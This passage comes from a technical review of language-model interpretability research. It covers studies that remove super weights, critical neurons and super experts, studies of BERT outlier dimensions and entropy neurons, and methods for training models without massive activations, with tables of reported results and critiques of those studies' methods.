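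Su and colleagues improved some scores with nearly the opposite change, keeping the first token's large values large between full-attention layers, where they normally shrink in the team's hybrid models. Without retraining, this raised average accuracy on four retrieval tasks from 35.3% to 37.1% and hardly affected common-sense tests. Most of the gain came from two of the retrieval tasks, where accuracy rose by about 4 and 2 points, while another showed no gain. The method needs a normal run on each text first, to record the values it will hold in place. Training evidently does not produce the best first-token vector for every task, but these experiments give no general reason to weaken massive activations.

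## Can removing one weight or a few neurons disable a model?

Removing a single weight can disable some language models, and many others fail when a few weights, channels or neurons are removed together. These critical units are usually in the blocks that produce the massive activations, so most of these experiments disrupt the same mechanism at different points. Nearly all the experiments set the units to zero, so they test only whether a trained model fails without them.

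### Finding a super weight with one prompt

Yu and colleagues located super weights by comparing the numbers that enter and leave each layer's down-projection. If xₖ is the activation of neuron k at some token, and wⱼₖ is the weight from neuron k to channel j, the output in channel j is

yⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖxₖ

When one activation and its weight are both far larger than the rest, their product makes up nearly the whole sum. The weight's position is then given by the neuron where the input spikes and the channel where the output spikes. In Llama-7B, the spikes were in the third layer, at neuron 7003 and channel 3968. The search needs only one short prompt. The researchers then set the weight to zero and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared.

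Most of the models had one to three super weights. Phi-3-mini had six, which connect two neurons to the same three channels. OLMo-1B had two, which both write to channel 1764. The table shows Llama-7B's average accuracy on seven tests.

| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 | 764 |
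| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 | 476 |

Guessing would give an average of about 29%, so the damaged model did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy fell most on LAMBADA, from 73.5% to 0.5%. In this test, a model must supply the last word of a passage without a list of options. On LAMBADA prompts, the damaged model gave "the" about twice its usual probability, the full stop about five times and the comma about ten times.

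The 42% recovery from restoring the massive activation is probably an overestimate. Two of the seven restored scores, on HellaSwag and Winogrande, match those of the intact model to two decimal places. That would be surprising in a model with a perplexity of 721, and it may be a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovered share is about 31%. The share is about 10% on both kinds of text when measured by loss instead of accuracy.

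The rest of the loss may come from the super weight's smaller effects on other tokens, but the restoration may also have missed some massive activations. LLaMA2-7B has them at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. If Llama-7B does too, restoring only one massive activation would leave the others damaged. Restoring all of them would show how much of the remaining loss comes from tokens without massive activations.

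### The replication and its negative results

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), researchers at Amazon Web Services repeated the removal in five models, using coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues, and all five models collapsed.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Accuracy on a science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
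| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The Amazon researchers had no published coordinates for five other models, so they removed the two largest down-projection weights instead. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in every language model. But they also chose the weights differently in these models, so the negative results may only mean that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

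Results from Llama-3.2-1B support that explanation. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched the model for activation spikes and found four super weights. When they removed all four, the model produced repeated fragments instead of solving a simple equation. All four weights come from neuron 1417, which other researchers identified as the main source of the model's massive activations.

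The negative result for Gemma-2-9B is more likely to reflect a real difference, because another study, described below, also failed to disable Gemma 2 models by attacking one layer.

### Training only the largest weights

The Amazon researchers tested whether training only the few weights that matter most is an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task. They trained selected weights on science questions, froze the rest, and compared the results with LoRA, a common method that trains two small matrices and uses their product to adjust every weight in a much larger one. The table shows accuracy for OLMo-1B. Guessing would score about 25%.

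| What was free to change | Trainable numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.7% |
| 100 "super weights" | 100 | 25.3% |
| 4,096 "super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| The 4,096 and their neighbours in the matrix | 36,864 | 25.6% |
| 4,096 random down-projection weights | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Down-projections, through LoRA | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

Training the selected weights destroyed the model's ability to answer, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights improved it. The failure therefore cannot be explained by the number of weights trained.

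It is less clear that the failure concerns super weights. Yu and colleagues list only two in OLMo-1B, so at least 98 of the 100 trained weights were not super weights. The paper reporting the failure also describes the selection in two ways. Its methods section describes a ranking by size, which the replication had shown to be unreliable, while its limitations section refers to the published coordinates. The safest reading is that training only a model's largest weights can ruin it.

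The learning rate, which controls how far each weight moves per step and was the same in every run, may have caused the collapse. More than a third of the selected weights changed by over 10%, and a lower rate might have avoided the collapse. Yu and colleagues found that making a super weight somewhat larger could slightly improve accuracy, so a moderate change to one such weight is not always harmful. The comparison with random weights also used only a single run in one model.

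### Critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest group of units whose removal would disable a model. They added random noise 100 times to the vectors of a 30-token text and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. They then set units to zero one after another, starting with the top-ranked, until perplexity on the text was at least ten times its original value.

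This took between 3 and 45 units in each of 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing three units raised the perplexity of Gemma-7B from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, while removing 45 from Qwen2.5-32B raised it only from 7.4 to 101. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold increase instead, removing even 1,000 units from Qwen2.5-32B was not enough. The larger groups may also include units that don't matter, because the search added units in a fixed order and never tried leaving one out.

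Qin and colleagues did try every combination in two models whose groups had four units. Llama-3.2-1B had an original perplexity of 17.9.

| Units set to zero in Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Removing this whole group of units disables the model, but removing any one of them does not. A researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered much.

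Qin and colleagues define a neuron only by a layer and an index, so it is not obvious what they count as one. They place most of the critical neurons in the "down_proj" component and test the gate and up matrices separately, which suggests that a neuron is one output of one matrix. A critical neuron in the down-projection would then be what a single feed-forward block adds to one channel, in the terminology used here.

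The paper's neuron totals do not fit this definition or the usual one. Its reported proportions imply about 62 million neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. That model has 16 layers, each with 8,192 feed-forward neurons and 2,048 down-projection outputs, for totals of about 131,000 and 33,000. The paper's count of 1.1 billion neurons in a 72-billion-parameter model is similarly hard to explain. The paper's tiny percentages are therefore unreliable, but the number of units removed does not depend on them.

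If the critical units are output channels, they may be the same four channels that Su, Li and colleagues identified in Llama-3.2-1B through its super weights. Qin and colleagues do not list the units' coordinates, so the matching number is only suggestive, but the results would make sense if the channels were the same.

Suppose four channels at the first token each hold 300 and the other 2,044 each hold 0.2. If three of the four are set to zero, the remaining one still makes up 99.9% of the vector's squared length, and the token's own content stays tiny after normalisation. If all four are set to zero, normalisation makes the other channels about 66 times as large as before, and the next block receives a vector unlike those it was trained on. This would also be another reason why the Amazon researchers missed the collapse in Llama-3.2-1B, since removing even the right pair of weights might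 have had little effect.

One result counts against this explanation. Qin and colleagues found that removing up to 1,000 of the units ranked as having the largest activations did far less damage than removing their critical group. This ranking should have picked up massive activations, unless it averaged over tokens and so hid values that are large only at the first token.

The researchers did not try replacing the units' activations with their averages, so the study cannot show whether the units carry changing information. They did multiply the activations by fixed factors. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B, which had seven critical units and a perplexity of 5.5.

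| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

The model still worked with the units at half their usual values, so it does not need exact ones. Normalisation could explain this, because it cancels a shared change, but it does not easily explain why the model collapsed between 0.5 and 0.3 of the usual values. Reversing the units' signs did much less damage than setting them to zero, which suggests that most of the harm from zeroing comes from losing the size of their values.

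Qin and colleagues argue that normalisation does not cause the collapse, because removing one normalisation step at a time from Llama-3.2-1B did not prevent it. That test is weak, since all the other steps remained in place and removing any step probably damages the model even when its critical units are intact.

Three models with 70 billion or more parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after their critical units were removed. Random answers would score about 25% on a test with four options, but the scoring rejected incoherent replies. The zeros therefore show that the models could no longer write an answer, though they may still have had the knowledge.

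### Massive weights

In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) studied the same mechanism through the weights before the down-projection. They gave a model only its beginning-of-sequence token, found the layer where massive activations arise, and picked the neurons with the largest activations there. They call the weights that feed those neurons, one row per neuron in each of the gate and up matrices, massive weights.

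Setting a neuron's gate and up weights to zero makes its activation zero for every token, which in effect removes the neuron. The researchers removed the top five neurons in one experiment, and in a second they kept only those five and removed every other neuron in the block. The table gives average perplexity on three kinds of text and average accuracy on five tests.

| Model | Intact | Top five removed | Only top five kept |
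|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2; 73.0% | 122.7; 39.4% | 21.0; 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4; 80.1% | 7,707; 38.9% | 6.9; 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.6; 81.3% | 1,135; 38.1% | 5.8; 76.4% |

The second test shows that five neurons in this block matter more to the trained model than all the block's other neurons combined, even in a model with 405 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues infer that training concentrates mainly on the massive weights, but the experiment only measures how important those weights are after training.

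It is also hard to judge the severity of a collapse from perplexity. Removing these neurons from Llama-3-8B gave a perplexity of 105 on Wikipedia text, while the Amazon researchers measured an infinite perplexity after removing three weights from the same model. Accuracy was close to chance in both cases. As with LLaMA2-7B, the infinite value may come from rounding.

Not every model family was this fragile. Mistral-7B lost much of its accuracy when Oh and colleagues removed five neurons, but the effect on Phi-3 models depended on their size. Gemma 2 was almost unaffected even when they set the layer's entire gate and up matrices to zero. Because the large values in several Gemma models grow over many layers, removing one layer's contribution may leave most of the mechanism intact. The experiment does not show that Gemma 2 would still work without its massive activations at every layer.

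### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. Su, Li and colleagues found that a few experts are critical despite the many alternatives, and call these super experts. They identify them in the layers where massive activations form. An expert qualifies if its largest output is above the 99.5th percentile for all experts and more than a tenth of the highest value in the model.

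Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts among 6,144, in its second, third and fourth layers. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, compared with 64 for the next-highest expert. The component that assigns tokens to experts strongly favours these three for the first token. Removing all three eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. Perplexity rose from 8.7 to 59.9, while removing three random experts left it at 8.7.

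Mixtral-8x7B has only one super expert among 256. It appears to be the same expert that Oh and colleagues found, allowing for differences in how layers and experts are numbered. Removing it reduced average accuracy from 67.8% to 49.4%, a serious loss but not a complete collapse.

The damage depended strongly on the kind of task. Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its score on nine tests from 70.2% to 55.0% in its ordinary mode. In its reasoning mode, where it writes out long solutions, its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 88.0% to 1.4%.

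The gap between perplexity and test performance was even larger for DeepSeek-R1. Removing its ten super experts raised perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2, but its average score on five reasoning and coding tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. After the removal, both models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. A small error at each token can start a loop in a long answer, so perplexity on ordinary text can badly underestimate the harm.

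The DeepSeek-R1 result has a weaker control than the Qwen3 result. Five of DeepSeek-R1's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token. A random choice among about 15,700 experts would rarely include a shared one, so some of the harm may come from removing heavily used experts, whether or not they write massive activations.

Removing an expert removes millions of weights. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) tested whether single weights matter as much by adapting the super weight search to several mixture-of-experts models. All of them had activation spikes, but only Qwen3 stopped producing coherent text when Wesel removed the candidate weights. The critical weights were in the same three experts that Su, Li and colleagues had found, all of which they trace to channel 940.

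Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is different because its training balanced the use of experts over larger groups of text, which let individual experts specialise more. No one has tested this by training models that differ only in how they balance experts. The search method also limits what the negative results show. In the other models, spikes remained after the first removal but no longer appeared on both sides of a down-projection. The large values may come from several weights together, and a model can have a super expert without having a super weight.

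The two studies disagree about how Qwen3 fails. Su, Li and colleagues argue that the damaged model can no longer recognise where a text should end, but Wesel found that at ordinary settings it often ended its reply immediately. Wesel got longer samples by using a temperature of 2.0. This makes unlikely tokens more probable, so it may have contributed to the gibberish in the published examples. The studies may disagree because of their prompts, since one used long mathematics problems and the other used short questions.

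### Repairing a model without restoring the weight

An independent researcher produced the patched OLMo-1B mentioned in the first section in about 16 hours on a laptop. Setting one of the model's two super weights to zero raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the model and spent 400 steps training a correction to the down-projection row that contains every weight into channel 1764, so that the damaged model's predictions matched those of the original.

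Perplexity fell to 25.2. This reversed about 93% of the increase in loss, but perplexity was still 45% above the original model's. The repaired model completed "Tokyo is in" with "Japan", where the broken model had written "the ocean". The correction pointed in a very different direction from the original row and was nearly three times as long. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model noticeably worse, so the repair depended on many small changes.

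This experiment shows that one small model can work well, on one kind of text, without a weight whose removal had disabled it. It doesn't show that the model can work without channel 1764, because every weight in the patch writes to that channel. The second super weight, which also writes to it, was still in place and may have made the repair easier. The researcher did not report whether the massive activation returned, or whether a patch to another channel would have worked.

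Oh and colleagues provide broader evidence that further training can reduce this kind of dependence. During fine-tuning, they randomly set some of the massive weights to zero, starting with 80% of them and gradually reducing the share to none. After 579 steps, they removed the top three neurons. Llama-3-8B then averaged 72.7% on five tests, compared with 40.3% after the same fine-tuning without random zeroing. That result used DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. With ordinary LoRA, random zeroing raised accuracy after the neurons were removed from 40.4% to only 47.7%. How well a model learns to work without these neurons therefore depends heavily on which other weights can change.

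## Are there single units that carry changing information?

Some single units carry information that changes with the input. The clearest examples are units that tracked grammar in an older kind of language model and neurons that adjust a transformer's confidence, and these are not unusually large. Massive activations barely vary from text to text, so they do not meet this stricter definition of a bottleneck. Large channels in BERT and in more recent models do vary, but nobody has shown that the variation is why they matter.

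### Number units in recurrent networks

Before transformers became standard, many language models were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and store information from earlier words in a fixed set of units. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with 1,300 units in two layers, trained on Wikipedia. They gave it the start of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the verb than to the wrong one. The task is harder when another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

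They then set each unit to zero in turn. Two units had a far larger effect than any other.

| Sentence | Intact | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. Neither removal did much harm when the verb came straight after the subject or only an adverb or two later.

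The ablation alone does not prove that unit 776 carries the subject's number. If the unit always pushed the network towards plural verbs by the same amount, removing it would also harm only the plural sentences. Recordings of its activity rule this out. An LSTM unit stores a value C, which it updates at each word t:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜC̃ₜ

Here C̃ₜ is a candidate for the new value, and the gates fₜ and iₜ, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old value to keep and how much of the candidate to add. In unit 776, iₜ opened at a plural subject and then stayed closed until the verb, while fₜ stayed close to 1. The unit therefore kept its stored value past the noun between the subject and the verb, and that value differed between singular and plural subjects.

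Other units also carried grammatical number, but they switched to the number of each new noun. That is enough to choose the right verb form in "the boy greets", which explains why the model still handled the easy sentences.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with 20 Italian-language networks. In every network, removing at most three units reduced accuracy to chance on agreement with a plural subject when a singular noun came in between. Average accuracy reached chance after two units were removed. Removing three units also brought gender agreement close to chance, at 52% to 56%.

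If so few units carry grammatical number, the network should make more errors when it must store the number of two nouns at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", it must store the number of "farmer" while still storing that of "boy". Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the networks would fail on the inner verb, "watches", and in such sentences the Italian network they tested did worse than chance. Italian speakers also made more mistakes there, but stayed above chance. This is unusually good evidence for a bottleneck, because it shows the limited capacity in a network with no units set to zero.

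### Memorisation in image networks

Another early study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), suggested that heavy reliance on single units is a sign of memorisation. The researchers trained image classifiers on three datasets after shuffling some of the labels. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. They then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and the networks that had memorised more generally lost accuracy sooner.

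The pattern also held without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images were more robust to removals than the five that did worst. In a separate group of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to removal correlated with accuracy on new images (0.914).

These results describe the typical unit. A network with one critical unit among thousands would look robust until the random order reached that unit. The results are therefore compatible with language models that handle new text well but collapse when one particular weight is removed.

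Morcos and colleagues also tested whether informative units are the important ones. For each unit, they compared its average activation for the class that activated it most with its average for all other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit's selectivity can be scored from 0, if it responds equally to every class, to 1, if it responds to only one. The correlation between this score and the harm from removing the unit was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small colour photographs. A unit can evidently carry clear information that the network does not need, perhaps because other units carry it too.

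In the photograph networks, replacing units with their averages did more harm than zeroing them, the opposite of the result for massive activations. This is probably because these networks turn negative activations into zeros, so the units are often zero anyway.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

BERT is a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that BERT and related models have a few channels, which they called outlier dimensions, with unusually large normalisation parameters in many layers. Up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values there, so these channels resemble outlier features more than massive activations.

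In these models, each layer ends with a normalisation step that produces

y = γx̂ + β

where x̂ is the normalised value of a channel, γ is its learned scaling factor and β is a learned constant. The researchers set γ and β to zero for one channel in every layer, which changes only 24 parameters in a 12-layer model. The table shows the loss when the models filled in missing words in Wikipedia text.

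| Model | Intact | One ordinary channel disabled | Worst outlier disabled | Both outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

The harm extended to other tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to judge how similar two sentences are, and disabling both outliers afterward lowered its score by 44.1 points. When they disabled the outliers before fine-tuning, the final score was only 1.6 points lower. The fine-tuned model depended on these channels, but brief further training could largely make up for their absence.

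The experiment does not show whether the model needed the variation in these channels. Setting γ to zero removes everything that depends on the input, but the researchers also set β to zero, which removes a constant. Setting γ to zero and β to the channel's average would remove only the variation.

The channels' values vary at least with how common a word is. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that these values correlate with a token's frequency in the training text much more strongly than those of random channels. In BERT's channel 381, the correlation was highest in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the channel also did the most harm. In channel 308, the correlation was highest in the early layers, but disabling the channel did the most harm in the late ones, so frequency cannot fully explain the harm.

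Without the two channels, BERT predicted common words more often and rare ones less often. Its attention heads also stopped focusing on punctuation and special tokens. So part of the damage may come from the heads losing their targets, as with massive activations, rather than from the model losing information about word frequency.

Outlier dimensions in newer models have a related but different role. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) examined the last layer of models such as Pythia-12B and found channels with extreme values for most inputs. These channels raise the probability of frequent tokens, but the other channels together can outweigh them when a rarer token fits better. The outlier channels therefore seem to provide a default prediction more than information about the particular text.

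### Steering with large channels

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that large channels have specific meanings and are useful for controlling a model. They chose channels using 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and used another 50 per subject for testing. Setting the largest channel to zero at every layer lowered average accuracy by 11.4 points in Gemma-2-2B and 37.6 points in Qwen3-8B.

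Size was a good way to narrow the search. The 100 largest of Gemma's 2,304 channels included an average of 89% of the ten whose removal did the most harm. But most of the 100 mattered little. Removing the hundredth-largest lowered the score by only 0.6 points, and removing the fifth-largest in Qwen3-8B lowered it by 0.2.

Gemma's top channel, 334, appears to have massive activations. Its value at the beginning-of-sequence token, averaged over layers, was 2,043.9 in all four example prompts, two about biology and two about mathematics. Channel 535 had a value of 932.1 at the same token and less than 16 everywhere else. Values at a fixed first token carry no information about the question.

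Channel 334 varies at later tokens, and Roh and colleagues describe it as a marker of the topic. In a question about fats, its value was 148.3 at "lipids" and 147.3 at "biology". But it was also 120.8 at "the" and 118.0 at "questions", so most of its size is a steady level that has little to do with the topic. Zeroing the channel removes the massive activation, the steady level and the variation together. The researchers did not try replacing the channel's value with an average, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the model depends on the topic information.

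Smaller channels provide better evidence of specialised roles. In the biology prompts, channel 2106 reached its highest values at words such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and its variance was 80.5 in biology questions but 33.5 in mathematics questions. Removing the tenth-ranked channel for a subject lowered performance by 3.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the tenth-ranked channel of a randomly chosen other subject.

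The steering method starts from a vector v, the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly minus the average for those it got wrong. It adds part of this vector to the model's hidden state:

h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v)

Here α sets the strength, and m is 1 for the chosen large channels and 0 for the rest. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy before | Steering all channels | Steering large channels only |
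|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | +1.51 | +3.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.6% | −0.14 | +1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6% | +1.56 | +3.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.3% | +1.47 | +2.42 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 38.8% | +2.70 | +4.63 |

These gains are probably too optimistic. The researchers picked the best settings for each subject using the same 50 questions on which they reported accuracy, so each question is worth two points. They tried 50 combinations of settings for the large channels and only ten for the full vector. With the number of channels fixed at 100 in Gemma-2-2B, the advantage disappeared, at 1.47 points against 1.51. With 500 channels, the gain was 2.07 points, but 500 is more than a fifth of all the channels. The researchers also didn't test randomly chosen channels in this experiment, so the benefit may come from steering fewer channels rather than from choosing large ones.

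### Neurons that adjust confidence

The evidence is stronger for entropy neurons, a group of neurons in the last feed-forward block, because researchers replaced the neurons' activations with averages instead of zeros (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*). Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

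Entropy neurons have large output weights, but they write mostly to directions in the residual stream that have almost no effect on the final matrix's output. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. The neurons make the residual vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks the parts of it that determine the tokens' scores.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the vector's length, the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token is still the most likely, but by a smaller margin.

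To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, then repeated the test with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found similar entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2-7B.

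One neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, becomes more active when a passage repeats. The model is usually very confident during a repetition because it can copy what came next the first time. Capping the neuron at its average level from the first occurrence reduced entropy during the repetition by up to 70%. By making the model less confident, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong.

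*INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that replacing the top 30 entropy neurons with their average values consistently lowered entropy in three models, while doing the same to 50 random neurons barely changed it. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing entropy neurons made models more likely to copy an answer from the prompt instead of using what they had learned in training. The shift was small, at 2.5% in Phi-1.5 and 6.2% in Llama-3-8B. Rescaling alone cannot change which token has the highest score, so these neurons presumably also have a small direct effect on the scores.

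A model can predict text well without this mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing each normalisation step with a fixed rescaling. In GPT-2 Medium, this raised the loss by only 0.025 nats compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Fixing the activations of the three main entropy neurons at their averages increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalisation. Removing normalisation also lowered average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53 and made the model overconfident. The loss of the entropy neurons' effect may explain part of that change, but Baroni and colleagues suspect other causes as well.

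Entropy neurons also do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training. That comparison does not show whether the neurons are equally active in both versions.

### Why size settles neither question

| Unit | Does it change with the input? | What the trained model loses without it |
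|---|---|---|
| LSTM number units | Yes, with the number of the subject | Agreement across another noun |
| BERT outlier dimensions | Yes, partly with word frequency | Much of its accuracy, most of which fine-tuning can restore |
| Largest channels in Gemma-2-2B | Hardly at the first token, somewhat at others | About 11 points on MMLU for the largest |
| Entropy neurons | Yes, for example when text repeats | Well-judged confidence, but rarely its first choice |

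The size of a unit's activation is a poor guide to how much information the unit carries, because size mostly reflects the average activation rather than how much it varies. The output of an LSTM unit always lies between −1 and 1, yet one such unit can determine whether the network predicts a singular or a plural verb.

Size is also a poor guide to whether a model needs a unit, since later weights may ignore a large value or other units may duplicate it. Puccetti and colleagues examined a BERT model in which two channels were large throughout training, but removing one of them alone did little harm. They therefore counted a channel as an outlier dimension only if removing it was also unusually damaging, which makes outlier dimensions important by definition. The failed attempts to find super weights by magnitude also suggest that size is a poor guide to importance.

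## Can a model be trained without massive activations, and what does it lose?

Researchers have trained several language models without massive activations, and most of these predict text about as well as standard models. Ablation could not have shown this, because it removes a unit from a model that was trained with it, whereas retraining lets the model learn another way to do the same job.

It is harder to determine what, if anything, a model loses without massive activations. It can match a standard model in perplexity and still do worse on other tests, or it may train well only at a low learning rate. The new design may also supply the same constant from a different place, so the model still depends on a constant even though the large activations are gone.

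### A learned key and value in every head

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra key k′ and an extra value v′. Both are ordinary parameters, so they are the same for every text. For a token with query q, the head's output becomes

(exp(s′)v′ + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)vᵢ) / (exp(s′) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)), with s′ = q·k′ / √d

Here sᵢ and vᵢ are the score and value of token i, and d is the dimension of a key. The head can put its weight on v′ when no token is relevant, so the model does not have to turn a token of the text into a constant.

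The paper compares three versions of GPT-2, which are a standard model, one with a learned sink token before every text, and one with extra keys and values. After 50,000 training steps, all three had the same validation score, 3.04. The paper calls this a perplexity, but it is probably the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Massive activations appeared in the standard model and the one with a sink token, but not in the one with extra keys and values. In that model, most of the attention went to the extra key, even in the first layer.

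Three other changes failed to prevent massive activations. One fixed k′ and v′ at zero, which gives a head an empty target whose score is always zero. Another added a learned term to the attention scores that depended only on the positions of the two tokens. The third added a learned constant to each head's output. Unlike all three, the version that worked lets a head add a different amount of a learned constant for each token.

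Sun, Chen and colleagues did not test what happens when the learned keys and values are set to zero in the trained model. If the model collapsed, that would mean retraining had moved the single point of failure into the parameters rather than removing it.

### The same change in a larger model

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model. In GPT-2, the extra keys and values again reduced the largest activations. But throughout training, the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The equal validation scores in the 2024 experiment had not indicated such a drop.

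In the larger model, trained on 100 billion tokens, the extra keys and values did not reduce the peak. Owen and colleagues therefore tried two other methods. Target variance rescaling adjusts the weights during training to keep their variance near a chosen level. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that acts on each channel separately. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning.

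| Change to the model | Largest activation | Median | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,416 | 0.8 | 50.3% |
| Learned keys and values | 1,512 | 3.1 | 49.6% |
| DynamicTanh | 47 | 1.8 | 49.9% |
| Variance rescaling | 235 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| Learned keys and values, with rescaling | 158 | 0.7 | 52.0% |
| DynamicTanh, with rescaling | 45 | 1.3 | 50.3% |

Both combinations eliminated massive activations, and neither was less accurate than the standard model. Rescaling alone is the fairer baseline, and it gave the best accuracy. Adding the learned keys and values to rescaling lowered accuracy by half a point, and adding DynamicTanh lowered it by 2.2 points, although the DynamicTanh model also used a different variance target. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

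The figures also show a weakness in defining massive activations relative to the median. With rescaling alone, the peak fell to a sixth of its original size but still counts as massive because it was more than 1,000 times the median. With learned keys and values alone, the peak was 488 times the median, too low to count as massive, but only because the median had risen almost fourfold.

The attention patterns suggest why the learned keys and values were not enough. In layers 3 to 6 of the larger model, attention concentrated on the extra key, but in later layers it returned to the beginning-of-sequence token. The model still formed its own constant, even though the extra key and value already supplied one.

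### Changing the normalisation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation in models with seven billion parameters and left attention's softmax as it was. They measured attention sinks with a sink ratio, computed on inputs of 64 tokens. For each head, the average attention that position k receives is

αₖ = (1/64) Σₜ Aₜₖ

where Aₜₖ is the weight that token t gives to token k. A head counts as having a sink if αₖ is above 0.3 for some position in the first half of the input. The sink ratio is the proportion of all heads that meet this test.

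| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalisation rescales a block's output as well as its input:

h′ = h + norm(F(norm(h)))

In a model with 4,096 channels, the second normalisation limits what a block can add to any channel to 64 times that channel's learned scaling factor. A block can then no longer add thousands to a channel unless that factor is very large.

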